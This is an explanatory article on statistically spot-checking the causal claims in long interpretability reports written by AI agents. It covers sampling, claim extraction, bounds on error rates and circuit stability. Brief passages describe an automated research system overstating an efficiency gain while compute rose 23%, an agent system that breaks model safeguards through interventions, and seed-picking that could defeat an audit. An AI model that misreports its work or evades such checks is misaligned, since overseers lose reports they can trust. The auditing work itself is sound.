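# Statistical spot-checking of causal claims in long interpretability reports

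## What is a mechanism report, and why check only part of it?

A mechanism report explains how a neural network produces a behaviour. Such reports come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies networks by examining their internal parts. Each report contains many separate causal claims, such as that one part detects a repeated name or that another raises the score of the word "Austin". Teams of researchers used to write these reports by hand, but AI agents now do much of the analysis and writing, faster than people can check it. A reader who cannot re-test every claim can re-test a random sample and calculate the largest plausible share of wrong claims in the whole report. Auditors and inspectors have worked this way for decades, but no published study appears to have applied their methods to interpretability reports.

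The way such reports are used is changing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has turned from its long-term aim, fully decomposing networks into parts, to work that should help AI safety within about 18 months. Part of that work is investigating why a model misbehaved. Such an investigation may name fewer parts than a full decomposition would, but people act on its findings, so a wrong claim in it probably does more harm.

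### Components, features, circuits and graphs

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and a head "attends" to the tokens it takes information from. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made up of neurons, transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities.

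Single neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as features, patterns that each ideally correspond to one recognisable idea, such as "a sport" or the word "digital". A circuit is the part of the computation responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph of it. The circuit reported for GPT-2 small explains one narrow skill and contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven main classes.

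An attribution graph is a finer map that covers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds it by replacing the model's MLPs with a "transcoder", whose units are features. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. The weight of an edge from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the edges show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

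Such a graph describes the substitute network. The substitute matches the original's output exactly only because the error terms make up the difference on each prompt. Without them, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the model on half of the test prompts. Even with the same output, two networks can use different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model.

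### How an experiment tests a causal claim

The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches a component off by setting its output to zero or replacing that output with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output, so they used averages instead.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component disturbs all the information it carries, including that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. To isolate the information about the landmark, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the component's activity, and inserts it into a run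 on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

In steering, the experimenter strengthens, weakens or inverts a feature and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the sum 36+59. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. This result seems to confirm the claim, but suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

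Re-testing even one small claim can take a lot of work. Suppose a report states that "head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the name that appears once" (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). This simplifies a finding by Wang and colleagues, who gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

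To test the claim, a researcher runs the model on the sentence and records how much higher "Mary" scores than "John". They then run the model on a version with three unrelated names and save the output of head 9.9. Finally, they rerun the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own, letting the change reach the final scores without passing through any other head. If the head supplies the name, the lead of "Mary" over "John" should shrink. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on every head and saw a large drop in the lead for three of them, including 9.9.

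The drop shows that the head matters to the answer, but not that it copies. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Across 1,000 samples, the rate was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The claim also says that the name is the one "that appears once". The three heads do attend mostly to that name, but Wang and colleagues traced the selection to a different group of heads earlier in the network, which reduce attention to the repeated name. So head 9.9 copies whatever name it attends to, and the claim as written combines two mechanisms. A checker who ran only the patching experiment would probably have passed the claim.

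An experiment can also make a true claim look false. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name-copying heads, other heads that normally play no part in the task took over, so the output changed less than the importance of the missing heads would suggest. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. They also warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. A report that generalises from sentences about Mary and John to names in general makes a further claim that needs its own test.

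### Agents as authors

Until recently the slowest step was interpretation, because someone had to look at hundreds of features, decide which belonged together and name each group. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step with a pipeline released in April 2026. The pipeline traces the neurons that mattered for an output and records which input tokens drove each neuron and which output scores it raised or lowered. It then sorts neurons with similar records into groups, known as supernodes. A language model proposes descriptions of each group, a second model predicts from the description alone how the group will behave, and the pipeline keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. On eight groups assembled by hand, the pipeline's descriptions of what drives a group scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect).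 Its descriptions of what a group does to the output scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

Those scores measure how well a description predicts the pipeline's own attributions. Interventions are stronger evidence, and Arora and colleagues ran some. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which is roughly what one would expect from the label. Switching off most of the other groups, one at a time, barely changed the top answers, so there is less evidence for their labels.

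A label can also be doubtful when the intervention works. A second study examined a prompt that gets the same model to give dangerous medical advice. The pipeline labelled one group "urgent medication reminders", and switching that group off cut the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero. Arora and colleagues nonetheless judged that the group seems to handle general instruction-following, so the label may well have been wrong.

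The output of such a pipeline is already about the size of a long report. ADAG produced 64 groups from a set of questions about state capitals, including the Dallas one, with one description of each group's inputs and another of its effects. The published diagram, which covers only the Dallas question, keeps the 50 strongest connections between groups. The 128 descriptions and 50 connections make 178 statements, each of which an experiment or a calculation could contradict.

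*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), accepted that year by two workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the reader's question instead. Its system takes a query such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" and sends agents along the edges of an attribution graph to find the answer. Each task needs only a written prompt and some tools, including steering, with no extra training. The system matched or beat methods that ignore the graph on three tasks: spotting spurious features, extracting knowledge that a model had learned to withhold, and breaking a model's safeguards through interventions. Success on tasks like these is good evidence for the final answers but weaker evidence for each step the agents report, since a right answer can rest on a partly wrong account. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash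 and colleagues, 2026) also designs its own experiments, averaging about 14 tool calls for every component it describes.

### Why nobody reads everything

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which by default cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At one minute per edge, reading ten thousand edges would take 167 hours. In practice people group, skim and follow the main paths, but Tan and colleagues still estimate that drawing a safety-relevant conclusion from a graph takes an expert hours.

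Prose written by an agent is shorter than a graph but not always easier to assess. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two machine-learning papers reviewed agents' attempts at research on the same topics. One of them, Viet Nguyen, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Re-testing a claim takes longer than reading it, because it means finding the code, running it, and often designing a new experiment. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one piece of interpretability research. Even at an hour per claim, re-testing a report with several hundred claims would take several hundred hours.

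### Drawing a sample

Other fields, too, have long had to vouch for more than they can examine. Auditors cannot trace every invoice, so they examine a sample and calculate how far a company's stated total could be off. A factory that buys parts by the thousand tests some from each delivery and accepts or returns the whole delivery based on the result. Election officials compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the machine count until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they can't get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

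These cases all have a fixed population, a complete set of items that exists before anyone draws from it. For a mechanism report, the population is the claim list, a numbered list of every claim in the report. A claim is a statement that a single re-test could show to be wrong. The error rate is the share of claims on the list that are wrong. It is a definite number, but nobody knows it without re-testing every claim.

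In a simple random sample, every set of claims of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn, which is why the re-tested claims can represent the others. If a fifth of the claims in a long list were wrong, twenty randomly drawn claims would all pass only about 1% of the time, so twenty passes are strong evidence that the true share is lower than a fifth. Someone has to fix the list before the draw, because an author who knew which claims would come up could take special care over those and neglect the rest.

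An upper bound on the report's error rate is more useful than an estimate based on the share of sampled claims that fail. If every sampled claim passes, that estimate is zero, and few people would believe that a long report has no errors. The checker computes a 95% upper bound from the sample, using a method whose result falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. The sample-size formulas give the number of draws needed to bring the bound down to a level the reader can accept.

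Suppose the bound for some report comes out at 8%. The 95% describes the method that produced this figure. If a thousand checkers each drew their own sample from the same list and did the same calculation, on average at most 50 would draw so few of the wrong claims that their bound fell below the true error rate. The 95% is not the share of claims that are right, nor is it the chance that this report's error rate is below 8%, though it is often read that way. For example, if an agent gets a fifth of the claims wrong in every report it writes, checkers of its work will rarely compute a bound of 8%, but whenever they do, the bound is false. To state the chance that a given report is good, the checker would also need to know how good such reports usually are.

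Every claim counts equally toward the bound, regardless of its content. A report with an 8% error rate could have all its minor details right and its central claim wrong.

### Random checks and targeted checks

Most readers who spot-check a report re-test the claims that look doubtful. Software can also make this choice. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which a language model grouped the features of 200 graphs, and a model acting as judge then flagged the graphs worth a person's attention.

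Re-testing the claims that look most suspicious is a better way to find errors than sampling at random. If 2% of the claims are wrong, fifty random re-tests will find one bad claim on average, and a checker who is good at spotting weak claims should easily find more. But the results can't be used to estimate the error rate among the claims nobody picked. Suppose a checker re-tests the twenty most suspicious claims and five fail. That 25% rate is probably higher than the rate for the whole report, because the checker chose claims that seemed likely to fail. It could also be lower, if the author hedged the sound claims, making them look suspicious, and stated the false ones with confidence. We can't tell which from the twenty results. Picking the claims that are easiest to re-test has the same problem, which is harder to notice because it doesn't feel like choosing.

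Checking a random sample is a slow way to find mistakes, but it lets the checker put a bound on the share of mistakes in the whole list, including kinds no one suspected. A checker with enough time can first look for errors, have the author correct them, and then draw the random sample from the corrected list.

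## How is a report turned into a list of claims that can be sampled?

A mechanism report usually consists of prose, figures and code, so someone has to turn it into a list of claims. How they divide the report determines what the error rate measures. Two people who divide the same report differently can get error rates that differ by a factor of two.

Most of the method comes from work on fact-checking. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) traces most current systems to FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a long machine-written text into the smallest statements that make sense alone, checks each one and combines the verdicts. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a system that also handles ambiguous sentences. Nobody seems to have tested these tools on interpretability reports, so most of the evidence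 comes from chatbots' answers and medical text.

### From sentences to claims

Suppose a report contains two sentences: "Heads 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 each detect a repeated name. Interestingly, head 7.5 then lowers its score." The list-maker, a person or a language model, first removes anything no experiment could contradict, here the word "interestingly". The list-maker then replaces each pronoun with what it refers to, so "its score" becomes "the repeated name's score", which is presumably the intended meaning.

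When Claimify can't determine what a sentence means, it drops the whole sentence. That is sensible in fact-checking, but in an audit it would reward vague writing, because unclear sentences would never be re-tested. It is better to ask the author what the sentence means and, if the author doesn't answer, to keep it on the list marked as unclear.

The list-maker then splits the sentences. The first becomes four claims, one per head, since each head needs its own experiment. The second becomes "head 7.5 lowers the score of the repeated name", which can't be tested until the list-maker adds the model, the prompts, the size of the effect and the baseline (whatever the experimenter substitutes for the head's normal output). Metropolitansky and Larson suggest adding context only if it would change the verdict. *TriQua* (2026) has a convenient format for the result, with a core statement (head 7.5,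 lowers, the repeated name's score) and the conditions attached as qualifiers.

Often the prose doesn't contain these details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements experts wrote for reproducing them. The list-maker has to get the missing details from code and settings files. Claimify puts such additions in square brackets, which is worth copying because it shows that any error inside the brackets is the list-maker's, not the author's.

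Errors in converting a report into claims are common enough to distort a count of failures. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) built ARATest, a program that compares claims with their recorded evidence. It found eight conflicts, of which four arose when software converted the papers into structured records and only two came from errors in the papers. So a checker should reread the original sentence before counting a failure.

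The last step is to remove duplicates. A main finding may appear in the summary, the body and the conclusion, but it should count once. Versions that disagree are separate claims. In both of the published papers where He and colleagues found errors, the numbers in a sentence contradicted the paper's own table.

Programs do some of this well. On answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, but they captured only 87.6% of the checkable information, and only about 80% of the claims carried enough context by the verdict test. Claims from a rival tool, VeriScore, also followed from the source 99% of the time but captured just 56.1% of the information. Checking only the claims on VeriScore's list would not reveal what it missed. These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models probably do better.

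*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) provides the closest measurement from interpretability. A language model extracted 186 claims from 50 papers. When 43 of them were checked against the originals, 84% needed no correction, and most of the others had only the wrong location. But the model extracted fewer than four claims per paper, and 135 of the 186 came from abstracts. A claim list for a mechanism report has to cover the body of the text in much more detail.

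### How finely to split

Suppose that head 4.3 does not in fact detect repeated names, and that everything else in the invented passage is right. The error rate depends on where the list-maker cuts:

| How the two sentences are split | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences as one claim | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| One claim per sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| One claim per head | 5 | 1 | 20% |
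| One claim per head, but two for head 7.5 ("it changes the score", "the change is a decrease") | 6 | 1 | 17% |

In real text, too, the error rate depends on how finely the text is divided. Iqbal and colleagues started from 276 medical answers that earlier researchers had cut into 5,755 small statements, and regrouped these into 2,524 larger units. In answers to consumers' health questions, 6.5% of the small statements were false, compared with 12.4% of the larger units. In answers about clinical cases, the figures were 10.0% and 14.6%. Much of the rise is arithmetic, since one false statement can make a whole unit false. Some may reflect new judgements, because annotators labelled the larger units by hand.

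Splitting claims finely can also hide an error. If the report had said that head 7.5 lowers the score *because* it reads the output of the four earlier heads, a careless split would list what each head does but drop the "because", and every claim could pass even if the causal link were false. Iqbal and colleagues warn of this in medical reasoning, and the solution is to list the link as a separate claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a related fault, in which the split changes the meaning and leaves true claims that no longer represent the original.

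Splitting sentences into smaller claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually yield "California exists". In their comparison, four tools extracted between about 7,400 and 27,700 claims each from the same collection of answers.

Under the definition of a claim, the list-maker stops splitting a statement once a single re-test could show it to be wrong. This gives five claims for the invented passage, because one measurement on head 7.5 shows both that the score changes and in which direction. The list-maker should write the splitting rule down before anyone knows which claims fail, and publish it with the error rate. A bound of 5% means little without the rule, and an author who could choose how to split claims after seeing the results might lower the error rate by splitting true claims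 into more parts.

### Kinds of claim

Each entry also needs a type, because different types of claim need different experiments. Claims about a component's role, such as "head 7.5 suppresses repeated names", are the hardest to establish. Patching alone could not show that head 9.9 copies names. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls for a further, matched intervention before anyone assigns a role, even if a researcher can also read the relevant information from the head's activity. The list should have separate entries for the measured effect of removing a head and for the head's role, since the claim about the effect can pass while the claim about the role fails.

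A claim's wording partly shows whether it describes an observation, an experimental effect or a mechanism. The coding rules in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treat "correlates with" as a sign of an observation, "causally affects" as a sign of an experimental effect, and "encodes" or "computes" as a sign of a mechanism. Seven language models sorted the 186 claims by these rules and agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In about half of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. Two people should probably sort the list independently and settle their differences before drawing the sample.

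A claim about a connection, such as "head 4.1 feeds head 7.5", can be false even when both heads do what the report says, because head 7.5 may get its information from somewhere else. To test the claim, the experimenter must change only what passes from head 4.1 to head 7.5.

Measured numbers are usually easier to check, since rerunning the code may be enough. The entry must specify what the number describes. If a report gives an average over several runs, a checker can't demand the same result in every run under He and colleagues' rules.

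Scope claims state where a finding holds, and a checker who ignores the limits can reject a true claim. In an example from He and colleagues, a paper compares two ways of predicting how well image classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures. The paper's preferred predictor did better on the four datasets named in the claim. It did much worse on a fifth (a correlation of 0.58 against 0.98), but the claim explicitly excluded that dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one method for finding features, also judges evidence for a stated proposition in a stated setting and gives no paper an overall score.

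A headline claim combines several smaller claims, as in "the model answers by finding the repeated name and suppressing it". It can be false even if every smaller claim is true, for instance if the named heads produce only a small share of the behaviour. It can also still be true if one of four named heads turns out not to contribute. So a headline claim needs its own re-test, and its entry should list the claims it depends on.

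### What each claim rests on

A checker who samples a claim needs to know which experiment, code and data support it. An agent's log rarely shows this. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a log records which searches an agent made and which code it ran, but not which result supports which sentence. In one case they describe, the AI Scientist, an automated research system, claimed to have made training more efficient. Accuracy had increased, but the amount of computation had also increased by 23%. Evaluators spent hours in the code and logs working out how the claim had arisen. Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that links every claim through reasoning steps to its sources, and measure the share of claims with a complete path.

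A spreadsheet can do much of the same work. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the record for a claim can name the file, the field the author read, the value found there and the comparison the author made. A program can then check the whole list and flag every value that differs from its source. It makes sense to correct those errors before drawing the sample and save the re-tests, which take more work, for claims that need an experiment.

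The record format that He et al. used has fields for a claim's conditions and for the result that would disprove it. Even so, they could turn only 54 of 243 claims into faithful automatic tests with evidence attached, and most of the rest needed some other kind of check.

Claims with no evidence stay on the list. A sample table in *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) includes the claim that a method works in real 5G networks and marks it "unsupported" because there is no trace of any such trial. The evidence column is also useful later because it shows which claims share an experiment and may fail together.

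### What the list leaves out

Even if every listed claim passed, the report could have missed half the mechanism. Auditors have the same problem with a company's books. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors can't rely on confirming recorded debts to find unrecorded ones. Auditors need a separate search for those, starting from a source outside the books, such as delivery records.

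Re-testing the claims a report lists cannot show how much the report omits. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this general point for filters that select documents for review, in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, and their argument also applies to reports. Suppose the same report is equally accurate in everything it states about two networks, but is complete for one and omits a great deal about the other. Re-tests of the listed claims come out the same for both networks, so no calculation from those results can distinguish the two cases.

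The way out is a second random sample, taken from the excluded material. Let the excluded pool hold *N* items, of which the checker tests *n* and finds none that matters. If *m* items in the pool did matter, the chance of missing them all would be at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*. To keep that chance below δ, the checker needs

*n* ≥ *N*(1 − δ^(1/*m*)).

Suppose a report on GPT-2 small names 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and nobody has tested the other 118. If the checker tests 31 of these at random and none affects the behaviour by more than an agreed amount, the checker can use the formula with δ = 0.05 to rule out ten or more omitted heads. Ruling out five or more would take 54 tests. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that the number of tests has to grow in proportion to *N*/*m* for any valid procedure, however it chooses the next item, so no procedure can do much better.

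Relevant sentences are harder to rule out when a filter excludes a large pool. In the worked example, a filter excludes 70,000 sentences, and a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds none relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the pool could still contain up to 853 relevant sentences. If the reviewer had found one among the 300, that limit would rise to 1,287.

A mechanism report excludes some attention heads, which are easy to count, but a checker can also sample other excluded material. One pool is the sentences that the list-maker discarded, and sampling them gives an estimate of how many claims the extraction missed. Another is the experiments that the agent ran but did not mention. Liu and colleagues criticize written papers for discarding failed experiments and abandoned ideas, and their alternative format keeps these in a tree that a checker could sample.

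The resulting bound covers only what is in the pool, as judged by the test the checker used. For example, a backup head will look unimportant when tested alone. The pool also leaves out features that the transcoder never learned, and it leaves out any mechanism spread thinly over many components unless someone lists the combinations.

### Freezing the list and drawing the sample

As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state explicitly, all these guarantees hold only if the auditors settle what they are auditing, and the rule for sampling it, before they see any results. If the author corrects the report after some claims fail, the old results may guide the corrections, but the auditors need to draw a new sample to assess the new version.

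A computer draws a sample using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number, called the seed. The same list, program and seed always give the same sample, so anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that the checker did not swap an awkward claim for an easier one.

Publishing the seed is not enough if somebody could choose it. Suppose 40 of 200 claims are wrong. A random draw of 20 misses all 40 about 0.9% of the time, so someone who knew which claims were wrong could try different seeds and expect to find a sample with no wrong claims after about 112 attempts, which would take a computer less than a second. Choosing the seed this way would make the audit's bound worthless, though trying out seeds has honest uses elsewhere. Iqbal and colleagues did it to divide their data into well-balanced parts, and settled on seed 202.

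To keep anyone from tailoring the list to the sample, the list-maker first publishes the list, or a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character), together with the sampling program and the planned sample size. The seed is generated only afterwards, from something nobody can predict or control, such as a public roll of dice. The program uses the seed to give each claim a random number, and the checker re-tests claims in the order of their numbers.

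### The example report

Later sections work their numbers on one invented report, the example report. Its frozen list has 200 claims, which rest on 20 experiments, ten claims to each. Every claim states its own numbers and scope, so the list needs only three types:

| Type of claim | Number | Points each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Connection | 40 | 10 | 400 |
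| Headline | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| All | 200 | | 1,000 |

The points represent each claim's importance to the reader, and we take them as given for now. Headline claims make up 5% of the list but carry 30% of the points. A simple random sample of 20 claims would include one headline claim on average, and about a third of such samples would include none.

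## What counts as a failed re-test?

Two competent checkers may give the same sampled claim different verdicts. They may run different experiments, or run the same one and disagree about how close the new result must be to the original. The choice of experiment and the required closeness both change the error rate, so the checker should settle them before the first re-test.

### Four levels of re-test

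The easiest re-test is a re-run, in which the checker runs the saved code on the saved data again. This can expose a number that the author copied wrongly, a missing file or a program that no longer works. It usually can't expose a mistake in the code, because the same code will produce the same wrong number again.

In a rewrite, the checker ignores the saved code and codes the experiment from the report's description. If the results differ, the description probably left something out. For example, Bai and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 where an agent had reported 0.66 from only the first 20 examples. Their replicating agent does not see the report. Other checkers should follow the same rule, because someone who knows the target number tends to stop looking for bugs after reaching it.

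Repeating the experiment on new prompts tests whether the finding extends beyond the examples the author happened to use. The new prompts have to stay within the claim's stated scope.

The most demanding re-test uses a different method. If the author inferred a head's role from where it attends, the checker might patch the head instead. Only this level of re-test does much to test the interpretation, and the method still limits which claims can fail. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions as well as in their graphs, so these experiments couldn't disprove a claim about how a feature redirects attention.

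A claim can pass a re-run and fail when tested with another method. Earlier researchers studied how LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, handles prompts that list which object is in which box and end with "Box C contains the". They labelled 40 attention heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 in three ways on 500 examples. Head 15.5 attended most to the correct object in 90% of them, the highest share of any head, and its output almost never favoured a wrong object. Replacing a fetcher's activity with activity from another prompt should lower the probability of the correct object. But when they did this to head 15.5, the probability rose by at least 1% in 15% of examples, and the head was among the ten that fitted the label worst on this test.

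If a report had based the label on attention alone, the claim would pass any re-run and probably a rewrite, but a strict checker could fail it after patching. By contrast, head 14.13's output almost never favoured a wrong object, but the head attended most to the correct one in only 2% of examples.

An error rate therefore can't be interpreted until the checker names the level of re-test. A report in which 5% of claims failed a re-run is very different in quality from one in which 5% failed a test by another method. A rewrite is probably enough for most measured numbers, but a claim about a component's role needs a second method. The frozen list should state the level next to each claim.

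### Published findings as an answer key

For a well-studied network, a checker could skip the experiment and compare the claim with what experts have published. Haklay and colleagues examined this shortcut using an agent that explains the parts of known circuits.

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components that matter. It studies one component at a time, and in each round it proposes several explanations and designs experiments to tell them apart. It can read attention patterns, patch activity between prompts and use the "logit lens", which converts a component's output directly into token scores. After 4.5 rounds on average, it writes a short description, and Claude then groups components with similar descriptions. For comparison, a simpler system gets a fixed set of results and describes each component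 in a single pass.

Haklay and colleagues took six published circuit analyses. Two concern sentences like the one about Mary and John, in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, another small open model. The other four cover comparing years, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour and tracking objects in boxes. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components. GPT-5 acted as judge, matching each description to one of the experts' labels. Both systems agreed with the experts fairly often but seldom completely, and the agent did about as well as the single-pass system despite its experiments.

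Such a match is weak evidence that a description is right. The judge picks from a short list of labels, with only two for the year task, so a vague description can match if no other label is closer. In one run, the agent said that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small picks out the recipient and carries positional information rather than the identity of the name. The copying test by Wang and colleagues contradicts the claim about identity, but "name mover" is still clearly the closest of the six labels.

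The models may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 small circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles, and GPT-5 recalled part of the circuit too. This would have been easy to miss because, while working on the task, Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit, mostly avoided the published terms and got some heads wrong. On the box task, Claude did not recall the paper but guessed a similar mechanism from one example prompt.

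To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy on the GPT-2 small circuit barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply, so both systems were evidently using the data. Their good scores at lower noise levels could come from memory or from an ability to detect the real pattern despite the noise.

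The experts' labels can be wrong too. A published analysis of Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text dataset, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

Whether 42% refutes the label depends on what the label means. If it means that the head favours the previous token most of the time, the claim narrowly fails, since a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 34% to 50%. If it means that the head does so far more often than chance would predict, the claim passes easily. The original analysis also covered only one task, so the claim may not extend to ordinary text.

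Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no labels. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same job are interchangeable. A grouping scores close to 1 if its members are much more interchangeable with each other than with outsiders, and below 0 if the reverse holds. For the GPT-2 small circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average, with large differences between runs. Swapping weights would be a good way to re-test the claim that two heads do the same job, but it can't show what that job is.

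### How much results vary

Even after the experiment is settled, someone has to choose a threshold for passing. If each of the 40 value fetchers must attend most to the correct object in more than half of the examples to pass, 12 heads pass and the error rate is 70%. Lowering the threshold to 30% of examples reduces the error rate to about 43%, and raising it to 70% increases the error rate to 80%, but none of these thresholds is obviously the right one.

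The choice matters partly because effects are often present but vary widely across prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the faster approximation researchers usually use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A claim based on one prompt can therefore be far off for another, even if it is accurate for the first.

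Whole circuits vary as well. Méloux and colleagues made 100 new versions of each dataset by sampling its examples at random with replacement (the bootstrap), then searched for the circuit in each version. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one, so identical circuits score 1. The bootstrap versions averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models, compared with 0.790 for fresh examples from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap score is lower, probably because each version repeats some examples and omits others, which leaves less variety.

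Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combined scores across examples and what it substituted for a component's normal activity. On the year task, the new circuit's overlap with the old one was only 0.086. The two circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the Mary-and-John task, changing the estimator gave an overlap of 0.071. The strength of the random noise used to disrupt prompts also affected which circuit the method found.

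A checker who finds a different circuit has not necessarily caught an error, though the result does count against a claim that a connection belongs to the circuit whatever the method. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the year task, 464 connections appeared in at least one of 330 circuits. About half of them appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 91.5%. Whether a rarely selected connection passes a re-test would therefore depend mostly on the checker's settings.

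Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap versions. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, meets that standard. But the exact effects come from one small model, and the circuits come from one family of methods applied to three narrow tasks. The overlap score also gives trivial and vital connections equal weight, so the vital ones could stay the same while the trivial ones change.

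Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to this instability by keeping only the components that survive changes in the data. Their procedure deletes each example with probability *p*, runs any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ of such runs, and as out if the method omits it equally often. Otherwise the procedure abstains. Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would survive any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

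*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

With their usual settings for image models, τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1. Raising *r* to 59 changes with the same τ would mean deleting 99% of the examples each time, which requires a large dataset. The certified circuits for GPT-2 small still solved every test prompt, with 58% fewer connections on the Mary-and-John task and 75% fewer on the year task. Because the repeats share most of their computation, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

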